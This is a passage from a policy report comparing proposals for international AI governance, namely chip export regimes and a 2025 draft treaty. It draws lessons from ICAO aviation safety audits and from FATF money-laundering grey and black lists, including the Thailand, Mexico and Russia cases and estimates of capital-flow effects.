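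A member could still use force after a veto at the Security Council. The force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member would have to state publicly what would end it. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the consent of the country that carried it out.

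A country can generally stop its own companies from exporting chips, but it needs a legal justification for bombing a data centre abroad. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a country that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how early a country may act against a threat. It would be difficult to argue that training an AI model justifies self-defence, particularly against a country that had never agreed to the limits.

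The draft also makes evidence easy to find, because it presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A non-member that trained a similar model today would use about four times the limit, even though the model would be far behind the frontier. A strike in response would probably be disproportionate, but the country considering it would be the first to judge whether it was.

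### How the designs compare

The IAIO proposal is the only one of the four that would restrict imports from a country as well as exports to it. The others rely on controlling what the country can buy or rent.

| | IAIO | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | 2025 draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The IAIO, after an audit | An International AI Agency | Experts from a central body, and other members | The United States and China, by consensus |
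| Test for access | Certification of the country's regulation | Compliance with the agency's standards | Membership, which a country can lose by not complying | Membership, with monitoring of chips |
| What members deny | AI chips, models and products; entry for the country's AI products | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips, and equipment to make them | Chips, equipment, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; a ban on cloud access is optional |
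| What they offer | Trade in AI, and monitoring for countries without a regulator | Access to chips, and help in using AI | Access to chips and models, technical help and cash | Supervised ownership and production of chips |
| Role of the Security Council | None | None | None | An appeal is one possible step before force |

The proposals also give China very different roles. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears about spying. O'Keefe would start with democratic allies but would allow China to join later, since the scheme would be much weaker without China if China built its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues make China one of the two countries in charge.

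*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October 2026 proposal by Salib and Simon Goldstein, would use economic pressure to get China to join. It argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development. It also argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Haves and have-nots

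The NPT recognises only the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. Critics have long called this division unfair. Belfield expects the same complaint about chips, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that might make it. Both imported many advanced chips in 2024 but had no effective regulation of frontier AI, so they could lose access under standards that other countries wrote.

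Belfield replies that the division need not be permanent. A country that came to meet the chip agreement's standards could ask the exporters to reassess it, whereas no country can become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT through good behaviour. Belfield adds that even China could regain access this way, which the American controls of the time did not allow.

The reply depends on how the exporters behave. Like the IAIO's certificates, the agreement would allow them to sell to a compliant country but would not require them to. A government could pass the laws, pay for a regulator and open its data centres to monitors, and the United States could still refuse an export licence for an unrelated reason. After one or two such cases, other governments would have much less reason to comply.

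A path back to access is also worth little to a country that cannot afford the chips. At 2025 prices, a thousand H100s cost about $31 million, not including the building or electricity. Benefit-sharing is a better answer for these countries, and O'Keefe treats it as necessary for them to see the agreement as legitimate. The benefits would have to be generous, because a country with no frontier developers gives up some freedom to regulate as it likes and may never have wanted to train a frontier model.

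Neither reply addresses who makes the rules. The 2025 draft is fairer than the NPT in one way, because its limits on training also apply to the United States and China, whose companies would have to give up the most. But those two countries would choose the head of the technical agency, approve inspections and amend the treaty for everyone else. Another member that objected to an amendment could leave only by surrendering its large chip clusters.

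Scher and colleagues say that the Executive Council could admit more countries and invite others to join its discussions without voting rights. O'Keefe would give poorer countries a say from the beginning and wants procedures to restrain the most powerful members, but does not propose voting rules.

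## How do aviation audits turn into restrictions on a country's airlines?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, writes safety standards and audits each government's aviation regulator. It can't punish a government that fails, but other governments use its findings or their own assessments to restrict the failing country's airlines. Several countries have lost air routes this way. Trager and colleagues modeled the IAIO partly on this arrangement.

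### What the auditors check

ICAO began mandatory audits in 1999, after member countries raised concerns at a 1992 meeting that some governments could not supervise their own airlines, as *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* recounts. The auditors do not inspect airlines or airports. They work through a list of questions about the regulator, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight elements of oversight, which range from having an aviation law to fixing safety problems once inspectors have found them. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives the formula for a country's score:

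score (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 90 of the questions don't apply to a country because it builds no aircraft, and the auditors accept its answers to 490 of the other 700. It would score 70%, close to the world average of 68.67% at the end of 2024.

Countries do better on law than on enforcement. The average score in 2024 was 78.3% for having an aviation law and 57.1% for resolving safety problems. The gap widened between 2014 and 2024, as average scores rose by 9.6 points for the five elements that cover laws, organisation, staff and guidance, and by 3.7 points for the three that cover licensing, surveillance and fixing problems. Under an IAIO, governments would probably also pass AI laws faster than they learned to enforce them.

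A low audit score has no automatic consequence. A Significant Safety Concern is the finding that alarms other governments. ICAO declares one when a country lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements and this puts international flights at immediate risk. For example, an airline might carry passengers abroad on a certificate its regulator should never have issued.

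### The legal basis for a penalty

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, requires members to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If they are not, other members do not have to accept the certificates or licences. Trager and colleagues note that China has put the same condition into its own aviation law.

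Articles 87 and 88 set stronger penalties, but failing an audit does not trigger them because they belong to the treaty's chapter on disputes. Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to an airline if ICAO's Council, a body of 36 governments, decides that the airline is defying a final ruling in a dispute between members. Article 88 requires the Assembly, where all members sit, to suspend the voting rights of a country in default.

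Few disputes reach the ICAO Council, and it decides even fewer, according to David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025, when it held Russia responsible for the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, and the appeal suspends the ruling.

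Article 87 is the nearest thing in aviation to the mandatory enforcement rule proposed for AI, but for eighty years it had no ruling to enforce. Individual governments impose the penalties that airlines actually face, and each decides for itself which airlines to let in. Aviation therefore works like the "basic" version of the IAIO.

### American ratings and the European blacklist

The United States supplements ICAO's audits with its own assessments. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators since 1992, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022). The assessments cover countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or have flights that American airlines sell under their own names (code-sharing). FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the same eight elements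 that ICAO uses. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) also lets the agency use other reliable sources instead of doing its own assessment.

The FAA places a country that meets ICAO standards in Category 1 and one that does not in Category 2. Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit airlines from a Category 2 country from operating in the United States. In the Thai and Mexican cases, it instead allowed existing flights to continue but forbade new ones.

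The European Union bans airlines by name. Heffernan and Schwartz explain that it asks countries to audit themselves and blacklists carriers with serious safety deficiencies, barring them from flying to or within the EU. The list can still cover most of a country's airlines. Srisamran and Kantaumong (2015) report in *FAA has downgraded Thailand's aviation safety rating to Category 2* that the EU banned Indonesian carriers in June 2007, two months after the FAA downgraded Indonesia, but had exempted four of them by 2015. A European ban is harsher than an American downgrade, but the EU can spare a well-run airline in a badly regulated country.

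### Thailand from 2015

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and declared a Significant Safety Concern on 20 March. The main problem was how Thai officials issued operator certificates, the licences that allow airlines to carry passengers. ICAO told other governments before it told the public, and within a week Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand (The Jakarta Post, 2015). South Korea and China also rejected Thai airlines' plans for new flights, while existing flights continued.

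Thai officials counted about 100 cancelled charter flights to Japan and some 30,000 refunded or changed tickets, according to Malay Mail (2015). The transport minister admitted that Thailand had struggled for a decade to meet ICAO standards.

New airlines suffered most, because a freeze on new flights favours airlines that already have routes, whether or not they are safer. The Bangkok Post reported that NokScoot, a low-cost carrier that had not yet started scheduled flights, had sold 20,000 seats on charters to Japan that it could no longer fly. Its rival Thai AirAsia X kept its routes to two cities in Japan and one in South Korea but had to drop a third Japanese destination, according to CAPA's *NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X set back by new ICAO-driven restrictions*.

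Under an agreement with Thailand, Japan soon relaxed its restrictions and let six Thai carriers fly charters from 11 April to 31 May. By early May, Japan was complaining that Thailand had broken the agreement, according to AIN (2015). ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website on 18 June, ninety days after declaring the concern.

The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 that December. Thai Airways had ended its last American route in October, so there was little left to restrict. Srisamran and Kantaumong, writing for a Thai bank, expected only a limited effect on airlines and tourism.

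Thailand's reforms required it to reissue its international airlines' certificates. In 2016 its regulator hired the advisory arm of its British counterpart to help re-examine the airlines. ICAO's auditors returned in September 2017 to check the corrections to 33 safety concerns, and ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017). By then eleven airlines had new certificates, and twelve others were banned from flying internationally. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Airfinance Journal* (2017) traces the ban to the same audit.

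The American rating took far longer to recover. Thailand had hoped to regain Category 1 by 2018 (Shepardson, 2025, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*). The FAA began its reassessment in November 2024, found 36 problems, and restored the rating in April 2025 (CAAT, 2025, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*). That was seven and a half years after ICAO removed its flag, although both bodies apply ICAO standards. One possible explanation is that no Thai airline was flying to the United States, so neither government had much reason to hurry.

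### Mexico from 2021

Mexican airlines depended much more on American routes. The FAA reassessed Mexico's regulator between October 2020 and February 2021, and downgraded the country on 25 May. Under the terms in the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could continue their existing services but not add any, and American airlines had to stop selling tickets for Mexican flights under their own names. Mexican airlines also could not put larger aircraft on their existing routes, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*.

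AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021) quotes Delta Air Lines president Glen Hauenstein, who said "This is not about Aeromexico" and blamed the Mexican regulator's procedures. Delta added that it could still increase its own flights to Mexico. The downgrade therefore penalized airlines that had not caused the problem and left their American competitors free to expand. That would make any government suspicious, and the FAA added to the suspicion by never publishing the details of what was wrong.

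Holmes (2023), in *Mexico's Airlines Safety Upgrade May Be The Lift Investors Have Been Waiting*, puts the Mexican industry's losses at more than $1 billion. Holmes is an investor and does not show how he reached the figure, so it is at best a rough estimate.

A year into the downgrade, FAA specialists found that Mexico had fixed the original problems, but they raised concerns about its aviation law, budget and hiring, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. The FAA sent experts to help several times and restored Category 1 in September 2023. It had first downgraded Mexico in 2010, so the earlier reforms had either not lasted or not kept up with the standards.

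Recovery times vary widely. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in May 2019 and Malaysia that November, and both regained Category 1 sooner than Thailand did.

| Country | Downgraded by the FAA | Restored | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9 years 5 months |
| Costa Rica | May 2019 | February 2021 | 1 year 9 months |
| Malaysia | November 2019 | October 2022 | 2 years 11 months |
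| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years 4 months |

### Have the audits made flying safer?

These cases show that restrictions can get a government to reform its regulator. It is much harder to show that they prevent crashes.

Comparing 41 accidents in 1944 with 23 in 2019 proves little, because the 2019 figure depends on what counts as an accident. ICAO recorded 114 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2019, according to AirlineRatings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus*. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the consulting firm To70 counted 86 involving large commercial planes, eight of them fatal. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data Show 2019 Was 7th Safest Year in Commercial Aviation* (2020) gives 20 fatal accidents. The figure of 23 is close only to that last count, so it probably includes only fatal accidents.

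The totals also aren't adjusted for traffic. Airlines made 38.09 million scheduled departures in 2019, so 23 accidents is about 0.6 per million departures. Civil airlines made a tiny fraction of those flights in 1944, so safety must have improved far more than the fall from 41 accidents to 23 suggests. But audits can't explain most of the improvement. They began in 1999, and *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) dates the policy decisions that notably improved safety to between 1945 and 1965. Aircraft and navigation equipment also improved.

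ICAO made a better comparison by taking the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 and projecting how many fatal accidents there would have been up to 2024 if that rate had held while traffic grew. The actual number was well below the projection. Using the lowest rate makes the estimate cautious in one respect, but the projection assumes that the rate would have stopped improving without audits. ICAO itself gives part of the credit to better technology and other safety measures.

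Scores on repeat audits rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. ICAO takes the average net gain of 4.94 points as a sign that its programme has a positive effect. The gain could equally reflect richer governments, foreign help, or the choice of which countries to audit again.

A stronger test would compare the change in a country's accident rate after a downgrade with the change in similar countries that kept their rating, but crashes are so rare that an effect would still be hard to detect. The world rate was 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures in 2024 and 0.11 in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. At those rates, a country with 100,000 departures a year would average one fatal accident every 37 to 91 years.

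### Ships and ports

Shipping has a similar system. The International Maritime Organization, another UN agency, audits member countries but can't penalise them. Ports penalise them instead, by detaining their ships or refusing them entry. Trager and colleagues add that ships from compliant countries can face costly inspections and delays if they have called at a non-compliant country's ports. This gives shipowners everywhere a reason to avoid those ports.

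Port inspectors can board a ship and check its hull, equipment and crew, so they don't have to judge it only by its country of registration. Shipowners can change that country with some paperwork. A government that loses business this way may reform, or the ships may move to another lax register. AI companies could also move, although relocating a large data centre is harder than re-registering a ship.

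### What AI could borrow

Aviation shows that an audit body can have influence without any power to punish. Japan restricted Thai airlines within days, with no international vote. Aviation also has a penalty short of exclusion, which the IAIO proposal lacks. When a country fails the American safety assessment, its airlines can keep their existing routes to the United States but can't add new ones. Countries could similarly let an uncertified country's existing cloud contracts run while refusing new ones. The FAA's technical help to Mexico is also worth copying.

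An airline that wants to carry passengers to Tokyo has to land in Japan, where officials can inspect the plane or turn it away. An AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet from a data centre in its own country, and a copied model can run almost anywhere. Enforcing restrictions on AI would therefore depend much more than aviation enforcement does on finding out where a service came from.

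Aviation auditors also had decades of agreed standards to work from when they started in 1999. They can check whether a regulator follows established procedures for licensing pilots or inspecting aircraft. Frontier AI has no equally settled standards, and any it adopted would need frequent revision. Audits would also have to be more frequent. ICAO carried out about 40 full audits between 2022 and 2024, and at that pace each member would wait roughly fourteen years between visits. ICAO monitors countries in the meantime and sends auditors first where it sees the most risk, but an AI regulator could be years out of date before anyone checked it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

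Even mature standards can fail in the country best placed to enforce them. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and exposed serious weaknesses in how the United States certified aircraft. ICAO could not ground the plane, so each country had to decide for itself whether to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from this that AI auditors must be independent of the companies they check.

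The same work attributes much of aviation's safety record to the industry and the public having the same interests. Crashes frighten customers away from every airline, and the major powers all want their citizens to land safely. ICAO has had more trouble where interests differ. Heffernan and Schwartz describe what happened when it drew up a scheme to limit carbon emissions from aircraft. China and Russia refused to join the voluntary first phase, arguing that the targets would penalise developing countries, and the EU threatened to bring back its own rules for foreign airlines. Limits on frontier AI may divide governments in the same way, because a country that accepts them could fall behind a rival that doesn't.

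## What happens to countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of countries with weak defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine governments. It does not ask anyone to penalise most of the countries it lists, but banks often do so anyway by delaying payments to them, charging more for those payments or no longer handling them. Even governments with no vote in the FATF change their laws to satisfy it. Trager and colleagues partly modelled the IAIO on this system.

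### How a country gets listed

The G7 countries and the European Commission set up the FATF with eight other countries in 1989. Its standards are 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are. Experts from other countries judge how well a government follows them. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the process in detail. A team of about five, including a lawyer, a financial specialist and someone from law enforcement, spends around ten working days in the country. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting. The government can dispute the draft, but the plenary decides the final wording.

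The report rates the country on technical compliance, meaning whether it has the laws and institutions that each of the 40 recommendations calls for. It separately rates the country on the eleven outcomes that Trager and colleagues suggest imitating, such as whether courts convict money launderers.

A country with enough bad marks enters a review and normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF agrees a plan of reforms with the government and puts the country on its grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The FATF updates its lists every February, June and October. To get off the grey list, a country must complete its plan and pass an on-site visit, as Algeria and Namibia did in June 2026, according to the FATF (2026).

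Countries that refuse to cooperate, or make too little progress, can end up on the black list. The FATF usually warns them first. In October 2026, for example, it expressed significant concern about Vietnam's slow progress and said it would consider next steps if it saw no tangible improvement by its next meeting, according to *International cooperation*, a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA.

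The table combines FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, with the October changes reported in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

| Status | What the FATF asks of other countries | Countries after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | To take the country's weaknesses into account | Iraq, Kuwait, Vietnam and others |
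| Black list, with extra checks | To make banks examine dealings with the country more closely | Myanmar |
| Black list, with countermeasures | To restrict financial dealings with the country | Iran, North Korea |

Recommendation 19 requires countries to be able to impose countermeasures when the FATF calls for them, and a country that can't do so gets a lower rating in its own evaluation. This requirement is a mild version of the mandatory enforcement rule proposed for AI. It has little effect on grey-listed countries because the FATF doesn't call for countermeasures against them.

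### Why banks act without orders

Grey-listing can make banks in the listed country unprofitable customers for foreign banks, even though it doesn't forbid any transaction. Most banks have few branches abroad, so they make international payments through accounts at foreign banks, known as correspondent accounts. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, cite a bank in Britain that typically spent no more than £2,400 maintaining such an account. Closer checks could add £7,000 to £20,000. If a bank in a small country brings in only a few thousand pounds of business, closing its account is cheaper than doing the extra checks.

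Skipping the checks could cost far more. In 2014, American regulators imposed $15 billion in fines for money laundering and related failures, including $8.9 billion on the French bank BNP Paribas for violating sanctions on Iran.

Lagarda and Verastegui believe that much of the banks' reaction is automatic. Many banks use software that rates the risk of each country, and they typically update the ratings when the FATF publishes a new list. A payment that used to go straight through may then have to wait for an employee to review it.

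The banks that lose business often press their own government to reform. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book about the lists, gave the Philippines as an example in a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Lending by foreign banks changed little when the FATF first grey-listed the country, but fell steeply once it threatened to move the country to a worse category. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos working abroad, and money-transfer companies campaigned for new laws.

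Banks pay attention to the FATF because their own regulators punish carelessness. A cloud company that faced no fine and could not lose its licence would have less reason to avoid customers from an uncertified country. The sample data-centre licence in the IAIO proposal might give companies a stronger reason, but only where the national regulator was willing to withdraw licences.

### How much money stops flowing?

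Collin and colleagues studied monthly records of payments between customers in 225 countries and territories from 2004 to mid-2014. The records came from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the FATF listed a country, the number of payments it received fell by 7–10%, while the number it sent did not change consistently.

They also compared levels of listing. At the mildest level, the FATF asked its members only to consider the information it had published, yet payments to the listed countries still fell by about 8%. This is good evidence that banks do more than the FATF asks of them. Payments to Iran and North Korea, the only countries facing countermeasures, fell much further, by between a third and nearly nine-tenths depending on which other factors the model included. Both countries were also under heavy sanctions, so the FATF's listing doesn't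 account for the whole fall.

Collin and colleagues found that the decline was more likely in payments from countries with weak controls on money laundering. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks act out of fear of their regulators, because that fear should have reduced payments most from countries with strict regulators.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks and investors enforce the FATF's standards by restricting access to capital. She estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending to a country by about 15%. The estimate used data from 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, only ten of which the FATF had listed.

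The largest well-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), published by the International Monetary Fund. The paper covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of them grey-listed. Because capital inflows also depend on factors such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method called lasso to select the control variables that mattered from 2,842 candidates. Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%.

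This figure is a share of *quarterly* GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion in inflows a quarter. The loss does not continue indefinitely, since inflows in the data rebounded after the initial fall.

Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect in a larger sample of 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325–650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. They estimated the total annual cost at around 1% of GDP. Advanced economies lost roughly half as much as developing ones.

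Inflows were lower by 1.2–1.4% of quarterly GDP just after the FATF listed a country than just before. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40–70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. A 2009 study by Kudrle, cited in Kida and Paetzold's review of earlier work, found little systematic change in bank flows to 38 tax havens. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) challenged the market explanation. Case-Ruchala and Nance later reran Morse's model without the control variables, which were missing for many countries. This raised the number of observations from 656 to 2,680, and the estimated fall in bank lending shrank to less than 3%, which was not statistically significant. In their most rigorous tests, they also found no significant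 effect on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

| Study | Countries studied | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | 225 | 7–10% fewer payments received |
| Morse | 39, of which 10 listed | Bank lending about 15% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81, of which 28 listed | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 135, of which 47 listed | No significant change in bank lending |
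| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure different things. A 10% fall in the number of payments could have little effect on the total value if banks mostly turn away small transfers. The tax havens Kudrle studied are also unusual, because some of their customers may value secrecy more than a good reputation.

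The estimate also depends on the period studied. Kida and Paetzold compared the three quarters on either side of the listing with normal times, and left out the following year. When they narrowed the window to one quarter on either side, their estimate fell from 7.6% to 4.8%. Annual data could miss much of a drop that lasted only a few months.

Investors may also react before the FATF publishes anything, because an evaluation takes more than a year and people who follow a country closely can often guess the result. A study that looks only for a jump on the publication date will therefore underestimate the economic cost of the whole process. On the other hand, a study that doesn't account for bad regulation will overestimate the effect of being listed. The FATF lists countries because their financial systems are badly regulated, and that may put off investors with or without a list.

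The effect may have changed over time as well. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, finds that listing was associated mainly with harm from 2008 to 2015 but with some benefits later. From February 2016, the FATF added only countries that had committed to a reform plan, so investors may have taken a listing as a sign that a government had started to deal with the problem.

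Researchers also disagree about how banks respond to the FATF's lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who help banks check their customers, and found that the lists matter little in banks' systems. Banks consult dozens or hundreds of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients. None of the 107 questions in a standard questionnaire that large banks use to assess one another is about the FATF's lists. Lagarda and Verastegui instead describe automatic reactions, but they infer these mostly from the timing of the money flows. Direct evidence is limited on both sides, and Case-Ruchala and Nance conducted only seven interviews.

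Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, because they studied many listed countries and got similar results from three methods. The null results are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Case-Ruchala and Nance's most rigorous estimate for bank lending was compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so it couldn't rule out even Morse's 15%.

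A loss of 1% of GDP would worry most finance ministers, but a government that badly wanted to keep its policy could bear it. Some of the money may still arrive through cryptocurrency or informal transfer networks, which Lagarda and Verastegui would miss because they counted only formal financial flows.

The threat of financial harm may matter more than the harm itself. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the power of the lists a "rational myth", meaning that governments reform because they expect financial harm, whether or not it would come. The FATF has spent decades building this expectation. A new AI body would start without it, and would probably have to show that its certificates affected trade before governments feared losing them.

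### Better laws, uncertain results

The evidence that listing changes laws is much stronger. Morse said in her talk that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. Almost every listed country adopted such a law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Overall, listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. None of them had a strong law in 2009, so they are unlikely to have simply been keener on reform. The listed countries that depended most on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest.

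By the FATF's own figures, technical compliance with its standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But a country can pass all the laws the FATF wants and then fail to enforce them. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states fully or largely meet the requirement to make money laundering a crime, yet leaked documents and field experiments show that banks often fail to screen their customers. Wealthy countries were among the worst offenders. In 2025 the FATF found that nearly 70% of the countries it had assessed had major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

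Governments have sometimes timed legislation to FATF meetings. Collin and colleagues report that Afghanistan passed a special law the day before an FATF plenary to avoid moving to a worse category. The Philippines passed a law for a similar reason less than a month before another meeting. The timing suggests that these laws were meant primarily to satisfy the FATF, though they may also have been good laws. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in repeated rounds of superficial compliance while damaging their economies.

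Nobody knows whether there is less money laundering as a result, because criminals don't report how much they launder and researchers have no reliable total to track. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate only 0.1–1.1% of illicit funds, but add that these figures leave out any crimes the rules deter. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse said that countries had fewer and less deadly ones after adopting comprehensive laws on terrorist financing. She cautioned that the laws may not be the cause, since a government worried enough to pass one is probably taking other measures too.

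The FATF has responded with a fifth round of evaluations that puts more weight on how well a country's system works in practice. The round began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. The FATF (2026) adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February, and on Canada and Türkiye in June. It is too early to tell whether governments will find the new tests harder to satisfy with paperwork. An AI certifying body would have one advantage here, because large data centres are easier to find and count than laundered money.

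### The cost to small and poor countries

Banks sometimes go beyond extra checks and leave a country altogether, which the industry calls "de-risking". Morse said that Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once operated may now have only one, which can charge more because it has no competition. For a time, no international bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. New rules on how much capital banks must hold also made small markets less attractive, so the FATF was not solely responsible.

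The people who lose access to banking have usually done nothing wrong. A family waiting for money from a relative abroad may get it late, pay more for the transfer or not get it at all. The FATF has told banks to assess customers individually instead of abandoning whole countries. However, it can't stop a bank from closing accounts or order it to return when the country leaves the list.

Small countries may also have less reason to adopt the rules. Morse gave the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws if it has little financial crime. Even if only 1% of the money passing through the American financial system were criminal, that would be far more than any criminal money in Fiji. Al-Jarani's *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* criticises the burden that the campaign against terrorist financing places on developing countries.

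These countries also have little say in the FATF's rules. The FATF had 39 members when Morse spoke in 2023, but more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow its standards, most of them through regional bodies. Some joined these bodies under pressure. The FATF has since started inviting a few non-members to its meetings as guests. In October 2025 Nigeria and Jamaica took part as guests for the first time, alongside Kenya, according to the FATF (2025). Guests can speak for their regions, but adding three guests does little to change who writes the rules.

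Other reforms may help more. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review, giving priority to its members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors. The least developed countries now get more time to reform. In June 2026 it amended its recommendation on terrorism sanctions so that the sanctions would not block money and goods for humanitarian aid, according to the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Підсумки Пленарного засідання FATF, 17-19 червня 2026 року* (2026).

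AI companies could abandon small markets in the same way. A cloud provider might refuse all customers from a country that hadn't yet failed certification but was likely to, particularly if those customers brought in little revenue. The IAIO proposal offers monitoring to countries that can't afford a regulator, but it doesn't require any company to keep serving them.

### Russia's suspension

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia lost its place at FATF meetings but still had to follow the standards, and it remained a member of the FATF's regional body for Eurasia. Remitso's *What Happened at the February 2026 FATF Plenary?* (2026) still listed Russia as suspended.

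Suspension is a different penalty from listing. Russia's suspension took away its say in the FATF's decisions but included no call for banks to examine Russian customers more closely. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on the black list, but after the October 2026 meeting that list still contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Russia was not on the grey list either.

There is a reasonable case for leaving Russia off the lists. The FATF is supposed to list countries based on their controls on illicit finance, and its 2019 evaluation of Russia was fairly favourable. If the members listed countries for starting wars, governments might trust the technical findings less. But the FATF decides by consensus, so governments friendly to Russia could keep it off the lists even if its controls had become much worse. China and India are members and have bought large amounts of Russian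 oil since the invasion.

Membership alone does not protect a country. Türkiye is a member, but Morse recounted that the FATF threatened to suspend it because it was slow to change its laws. It later spent time on the grey list. Türkiye's case was about its laws on illicit finance, whereas listing Russia would have required members to take sides in a war. An AI certifying body that worked by consensus could face the same difficulty with a powerful country.

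Governments that want to go further than the FATF can do so on their own. In October 2026, *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Daily News, reported that European banks were blocking more and more accounts held by people with Russian passports, and that Russia was now on a list of countries with a high risk of money laundering. This was presumably the European Union's own list, which the Commission draws up separately from the FATF's (European Commission, *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*). The EU did not need China's or India's agreement to add Russia to that list, but its rules bind only banks under EU law.

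## Why would member countries carry out the penalties?

A regulator can fine a bank that ignores warnings about a customer, but no regulator oversees governments. If a member of the International AI Organization (IAIO) kept selling chips to an uncertified country, only the other members could punish it, and they would lose trade by doing so. The mandatory enforcement rule is meant to solve this problem by putting each member's own certificate at risk. It could hold an established scheme together, but it would do little to get one started and could fail quickly if a large market left.

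### The free-rider problem

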